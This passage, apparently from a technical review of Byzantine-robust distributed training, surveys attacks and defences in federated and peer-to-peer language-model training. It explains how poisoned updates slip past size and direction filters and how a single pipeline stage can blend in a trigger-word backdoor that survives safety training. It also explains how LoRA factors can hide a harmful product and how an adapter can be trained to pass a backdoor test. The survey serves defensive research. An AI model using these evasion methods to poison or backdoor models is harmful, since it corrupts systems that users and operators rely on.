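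Zhao and colleagues compared 13 rules against six older attacks and one of their own. They conclude that most older attacks fail when the server selects only a tenth of a large pool of workers, since few attackers then take part. Their results for digits support this, but those for photographs don't. For example, MultiKrum's accuracy on photographs fell to 16.5 per cent under *A Little Is Enough*.

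Their own attack starts from updates that a filter would accept, chooses ones near the edge of the accepted region, and flips some of the signs. On photographs, it cut SignGuard to 20.7 per cent and divide-and-conquer to 15.4 per cent. FLAME, which also looks at direction, kept 82.1 per cent. But an older attack that alters only a few well-chosen parameters cut FLAME to 23.5 per cent, although most other rules withstood that attack. None of the 13 rules did well in every test on photographs, so an operator who picked one by its score against a single attack could easily pick badly.

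### The error that no rule can remove

A better filter can't fully solve this problem, because the server doesn't receive all the information it would need. In a simpler version of the last example, eight workers send 0 and two send 12. If the two are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are Byzantine, the honest mean is 3. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any estimate it gives is off by at least 1.5 in one of the two cases.

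Keeping records doesn't help here, because the workers with rare data send 12 in every round, just as persistent attackers would. In the earlier argument about rules without memory, by contrast, rare gradients came from different workers in turn when everyone was honest.

Bareilles and colleagues proved that κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f) for every rule, which here gives a bound of 2/6. A rule that gives the correct answer whenever all honest workers agree has to output 0. If the honest mean is really 3, its squared error is 9 and the average squared distance of honest updates from that mean is 27, so the ratio is one third, exactly the bound. This result applies to a single round and assumes nothing about where the updates come from.

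For a whole training run, the result depends on how one measures disagreement. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, distinguish two measures. One, ζ_mean, is the root of the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the average of them all. The other, ζ_max, is the largest such distance. Earlier work had shown that if only ζ_mean has a limit, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length below the order of

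δ · ζ_mean²

If ζ_max has a limit, Murata and colleagues proved that the best possible guarantee is of the order of

δ² · ζ_max²

Neither expression shrinks with more rounds or larger batches. The second is smaller when δ is below (ζ_mean/ζ_max)². In the ten-worker example, ζ_mean² is 27 and ζ_max² is 81, so the second is smaller for any Byzantine share below a third. If 19 workers have ordinary data and one has only a single class, ζ_max is much larger than ζ_mean, and the second expression may no longer be smaller. On real image tasks, Murata and colleagues found that ζ_max was roughly one to three times ζ_mean. At three times, the second expression is smaller only when fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine.

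Their algorithm reaches the second bound with a simple distance check. The workers use momentum, and the server keeps an update only if at least half of all updates lie within a radius τ of it. The radius must be wide enough for every honest worker to pass, and it doesn't depend on the number of attackers. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that gradients have a maximum length and very rarely stray far from their mean, and that all workers report in every round, so it doesn't cover phones that take part only once.

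A wide radius protects the honest minority, but it also lets attackers send more extreme values. In the ten-worker example, where most values lie between −1 and 1 and two rare workers send 12, the server needs a radius of 12 to keep the rare workers. Two attackers can then send −12 and pass the filter. The average of all ten is 0, while the honest mean is 3. A narrow radius would have removed the rare workers, and STRIKE would have produced −0.25.

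If the goal is a model that serves everyone, a filter that removes exactly the attackers still leaves some error, because the Byzantine workers may be phones or hospitals with real data that the model never learns from. Xu and colleagues showed that, apart from random noise, this error is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the largest distance between one worker's true gradient and the average over all workers, where δ is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the bound is a quarter of that distance.

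## 2025–2026: Language models trained by peers who do not trust each other

In the tests described so far, researchers ran the honest workers, the Byzantine workers and the server themselves, usually on their own machines. Since 2025, some groups have trained language models over the internet on strangers' computers, paying the owners for useful work.

Cost is the main reason to train a language model across participants, or peers, who do not trust each other. Developers normally train a large model in a data centre with thousands of processors on very fast links, because the processors exchange updates at every step. Few organisations can afford that. Newer methods let each peer train alone for many steps and then send one heavily compressed update, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. The first large runs of this kind admitted only approved peers. Open runs do not require approval,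 so their operators have to judge peers by the updates they send.

### Paying strangers for useful updates

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system called Gauntlet. Anyone could register, with any hardware and without giving a name. The peers trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, and received tokens with a real market value according to how much their updates helped. Participants called validators did the scoring:

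1. In each round, a validator picked five peers at random. It applied each one's update to the model on its own and measured how much the loss fell on a random sample of training text.
2. It repeated the measurement on text that it had assigned to that peer. A peer who had really trained on this text should do better on it than on the random sample.
3. It ran quick checks on a larger group. These covered whether the update had arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the peer's parameters matched the validator's copy of the model to within about three training steps.
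4. It combined the results into a running score for each peer and averaged the updates of the 15 peers with the highest scores.

Gauntlet rescales every update to the same length before averaging, which is stricter than clipping because it also stretches short updates. After averaging, it keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves up or down by the learning rate.

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
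|---|---|---|
| Equal length | One enormous update that dominates the average | A reversed update |
| Sign of the average | A huge shift in a single parameter, as in the attack on Krum | Small shifts in many parameters |
| Loss on random text | A reversed update, if the validator tests it | A backdoor on inputs that the sample doesn't contain |
| Loss on assigned text | Copies of another peer's update | A harmful addition to real work |
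| Matching parameters | Peers with an outdated model | An attacker who keeps an up-to-date copy |

The loss test is the biggest departure from earlier defences. In the million-parameter example, a reversed update applied alone raises the loss ten times as fast as an honest update of the same length lowers it. A validator with enough sample text can detect this difference, which a size filter misses because both updates have the same length.

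The test also limits quieter attacks. For small steps, averaging updates averages their effects on the loss, so if every accepted update lowers the loss by itself, the average does too. A peer who hides a push of 0.024 against the gradient in an honest update cuts that update's inner product with the gradient from 0.01 to 0.0076, so the update still helps the model. The peer might even make up the lost score by processing more data. Such a peer can slow training but can't reverse it while its updates keep passing the test.

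The validator can miss backdoors because it tests updates on ordinary text, which is unlikely to contain the attacker's chosen inputs. The running score doesn't help either, because it measures how much each peer has lowered the loss but not whether the peer's updates keep pointing in the same direction.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may fail to notice a malicious peer, and that a peer may send one bad update before its score falls. The second can happen because the system tests only five peers a round, so with 25 peers, each would face the loss test about once in five rounds. Rescaling all updates to equal length limits a bad one to a fifteenth of the average. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers in practice, but gives no figures. Its controlled simulations of the rating covered a peer with twice the data and a peer that had fallen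 three steps behind, but no attacks.

The system still needs some trust. In the version they ran, the validator with the most deposited tokens supplied the list of the top 15 peers.

### Seventy-two billion parameters

A larger run followed in 2026. It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Participation was again open, but each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which rules out the cheap fake phones used in earlier attacks. At least 70 peers contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round, and 16.9 of them had their updates applied to the model.

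Each peer trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds sending its update. To keep the transfer that short, it sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, in compressed form. Sending so few values rules out some older defences, such as the coordinate-wise median. For most parameters, more than half the peers are likely to send nothing, so the median would be zero and the model would hardly change.

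The run used Gauntlet's scoring and quick checks, and scaled updates relative to their median norm. The run's update rule has no sign step, so it doesn't have Gauntlet's limit on how far one parameter can move in a round.

With about 17 contributors, each peer supplies about 5.9 per cent of the average. In the million-parameter example, the average reversed direction once attackers passed 9.05 per cent, so two of 17 would be enough if the scoring let them through. Covenant-72B's updates were probably much less noisy than those in the example, because each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and honest updates based on that much text should agree far better.

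The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The validators rejected updates that failed checks, were of low quality or appeared to be copied, but Lidin and colleagues describe no deliberate attack. The run shows that open participation can produce a good model, but it is weak evidence about how well the checks would work against someone trying to defeat them.

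### Falsifying what passes between stages

Each Covenant-72B peer needed so much hardware because it held the whole model. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each worker only one stage, a few consecutive layers of the network. The first worker processes the text and passes its results, called activations, to the next. After the last stage, gradients travel back along the same route. Each worker uses the message it receives directly, without averaging it with others, so a false message isn't diluted and rules such as Krum have no set of updates to compare.

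In *Sentinel*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on 128 workers training a 600-million-parameter model in 16 stages of eight workers each. Trusted computers called verifiers sat between the stages. Each verifier kept a running average of the messages from its stage and flagged any message too far from that average by one of four measures of distance. Five violations led to a ban, as did a single message extremely far from the average. Workers could clear old violations by behaving well.

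Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at once, or about eight of the 128. The table gives the share of attackers that the verifiers caught and the model's final loss, where lower is better:

| False message | Caught, per cent | Loss with verifiers | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Random activations | 100 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
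| Subtle noise in activations | 100 | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Random gradients | 100 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Reversed gradients | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| One gradient sign in a hundred flipped | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The subtle noise is adapted from *A Little Is Enough*. In the activations, the verifiers caught both this noise and random numbers after about six steps. In the gradients, they caught random numbers in one step but needed 211 steps on average to catch the subtle noise.

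They never flagged reversed gradients, probably for the same reason a size filter misses them. If gradients are mostly noise, their running average is close to zero, so a gradient and its reverse are about equally far from it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to catch do little harm, and they prove that the error from undetected messages is at most proportional to the threshold. The experiments broadly support them, but eight active workers were enough to leave the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability on average.

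The verifiers needed the running average to tell attackers from honest workers. In a test where attackers sent outdated activations, verifiers that compared messages with the current round's average instead flagged every attacker, but only 23 per cent of the workers they flagged were malicious. The loss rose to 6.25, compared with 3.83 when they used the running average.

The method assumes that every worker is honest for the first 1,000 steps. After that, it still assumes that the verifiers, the first and last stages, and most workers in every other stage are honest. An operator who lets strangers join from the start can't guarantee that everyone is honest during those first steps.

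### A backdoor from a single stage

The Sentinel tests measured the damage by the loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who controls only one stage can plant a backdoor. Post-training is the phase in which developers adapt a finished model to particular tasks. They attacked a model with one billion parameters, split into four stages, that was learning to answer questions about finance. The attacker held the second stage and saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers.

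The attacker prepared a change to its own layers beforehand and blended it in gradually. The finished model responded safely to 80 per cent of dangerous requests without a secret trigger word and to 6 per cent of those with it. The loss on finance questions hardly differed from that of a clean run, so an operator who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

Gradual blending also made the backdoor last longer. After a further round of safety training, it still worked on more than 60 per cent of dangerous requests. When the same change was added all at once, the backdoor did not survive the training. This is another case of small changes adding up over many rounds. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence, so it is unclear whether a running average like Sentinel's would have detected the attack, since a slow enough change might become part of the average.

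### Two harmless factors with a harmful product

Many groups adapt a model by keeping its original parameters fixed and training a small add-on called an adapter. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a large parameter matrix is the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Each client sends only A and B, which together have far fewer entries than their product.

Some federated systems check and average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that the model uses only the product of A and B, which these systems don't check.

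Suppose clients send single numbers instead of matrices. One honest client sends A = 1 and B = 3, and another sends A = 3 and B = 1, so both products are 3. An attacker sends A = 3 and B = 3. Each number matches one that an honest client sent, but the product is 9. Including the attacker raises the averages of A and B from 2 to 2.33, and the change to the model, which is the product of those averages, rises from 4 to 5.44.

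In the experiments, two of ten clients were malicious. They steered the averages towards a harmful adapter they had prepared in advance, while keeping each of their matrices within the normal range. A norm threshold detected neither client, but it measured only how far A and B each lay from their own averages, not the length of their product, which is the actual update. The attackers had designed their matrices to stay within such limits, so this result was almost guaranteed. It does not show that a size filter on the actual update would fail.

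That filter would also take little computation. The squared length of the product is the sum of the diagonal entries of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. For a parameter matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and adapters of width 16, AᵀA and BBᵀ are only 16 by 16, and the calculation takes less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of multiplying A by B in full. A similar formula gives the inner product of two clients' updates, so the server could also run Krum on them. Dong and colleagues recommend checking the product but don't test this, and they worry that it would lose some of the efficiency of low-rank updates. That worry seems exaggerated for a check on length or distance.

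The attack raised the share of explicitly malicious answers from 1.4 to 6.6 per cent for a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, and from 0.3 to 5.6 per cent for ChatGLM-6B. The evidence on general quality is less consistent. In the paper's text, LLaMA-13B's score for similarity to reference answers falls from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the table it rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

### Asking an adapter questions

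An adapter's length and direction may not reveal a backdoor, even when calculated correctly. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what an adapter does. In the paper, 16 nodes, such as hospitals or law firms, fine-tune a language model without a central server. Each node exchanges adapters with three neighbours every round and averages those it receives.

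One malicious node trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a secret word. Without a defence, its neighbours ended up refusing between 48 and 63 per cent of such requests on average, although they had never seen a poisoned example. Honest nodes also passed the backdoor on to their own neighbours. Refusals barely changed for about the first ten rounds, then rose sharply.

The defence, CHORUS, gives each received adapter two tests:

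1. The receiver shows it an example in which a request with an unusual word meets a refusal, and then makes another request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, whatever the word is. All receivers of the adapter share their results and decide by majority vote.
2. The receiver tries to draw out a refusal sentence that the adapter may have memorised. It then checks how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce that sentence after seeing it in an example. A clean adapter changes a lot, while one that already knows the sentence hardly changes.

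The receiver rejects an adapter that fails either test. It doesn't need to know the attacker's word or sentence, and it uses its own adapter as the baseline for the second test.

Across two models and two datasets, CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter in every round and at most 4.7 per cent of honest ones. The attacker's neighbours refused at most 2.2 per cent of requests containing the secret word, about as many as a clean model would. Biswas and colleagues also ran each test alone in one setting, where the first missed about 10 per cent of malicious adapters and the second about 8 per cent.

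They also tried AlignIns, a filter that looks at the direction and signs of updates. It rejected more than a third of honest adapters and still missed between 3 and 25 per cent of malicious ones. Its default limit is one standard deviation from the median, and the most distant value in a group always lies at least that far out, so it rejects at least one adapter in almost every round. AlignIns was also designed for a server that receives every client's update, so three neighbours are a very small group for it. But using the signs from all 16 nodes instead of only the neighbourhood helped only a little, reducing the share of honest adapters wrongly flagged in the first round from 57 to 48 per cent.

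An attacker who knew the first test trained an adapter to pass it. By round 15, all the receivers' scores for this adapter were below the limit, but the second test still rejected it. The experiments did not include an adapter trained against both tests. Both tests look for refusals, so CHORUS would need changes to find a backdoor that makes a model answer requests it should refuse, like the one in the pipeline attack.

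### Doing the work again

The most direct way to check a worker is to repeat its calculation. The server cannot do this for everyone, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, show how a referee with little computing power can settle a dispute. The client gives the same training job to at least two providers. If their results differ, the referee proceeds as follows:

1. It compares short fingerprints of the providers' saved models to find the first training step where they disagree.
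2. It compares fingerprints of the calculations within that step to find the first one where they disagree.
3. It carries out that single calculation itself and sees who was wrong.

The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, a much weaker condition than the honest majority that most aggregation rules need. But honest providers can get slightly different totals, because different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the standard operations that always use the same order, so honest providers agree to the last digit.

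In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the repeated work by sampling. The trainer records a fingerprint of the model at every step, and a checker replays a few steps chosen at random. They designed the method to let one developer prove which data went into a model, so it does not yet check updates from many peers.

| Method | What the checker does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size or direction filter | Arithmetic on the updates it has received | Small, unless it compares every pair |
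| Gauntlet | Measures the loss with and without an update | Running the model on sample text for five peers a round |
| CHORUS | Questions every received adapter | 3.0 to 4.1 times the running time |
| Training Witnesses | Replays randomly chosen steps | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory, for a model with two billion parameters |
| Verde | Has a second provider repeat the whole job | At least twice the work, plus about 60 per cent for reproducible arithmetic on a one-billion-parameter model |
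| Cryptographic proof | Checks a mathematical proof of the calculation | At least 10,000 times the work |

Unlike statistical tests, repeating the work isn't affected by noise, so a false update that differs from the correct one by 0.024 is as easy to detect as one that differs by 1,000. Random checks work especially well against attacks that need many rounds. If a checker repeats 1 per cent of a worker's updates, a worker that cheats in every round has a 63 per cent chance of being caught within 100 rounds and 95 per cent within 300. In the earlier calculation with running totals, a push of 0.024 took about 1,700 rounds to match the noise. A worker that cheats only once has a 1 per cent chance of being caught.

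Checking a worker by repeating its calculation works only if the checker knows exactly what the worker should have done. Gauntlet deliberately leaves this open, because it pays peers to process extra data and improve on the standard settings. The checker also needs the worker's data, which federated learning is meant to keep on the phone or in the hospital. And if the data is poisoned, repeating the calculation gives the same poisoned update, so the worker passes the check.
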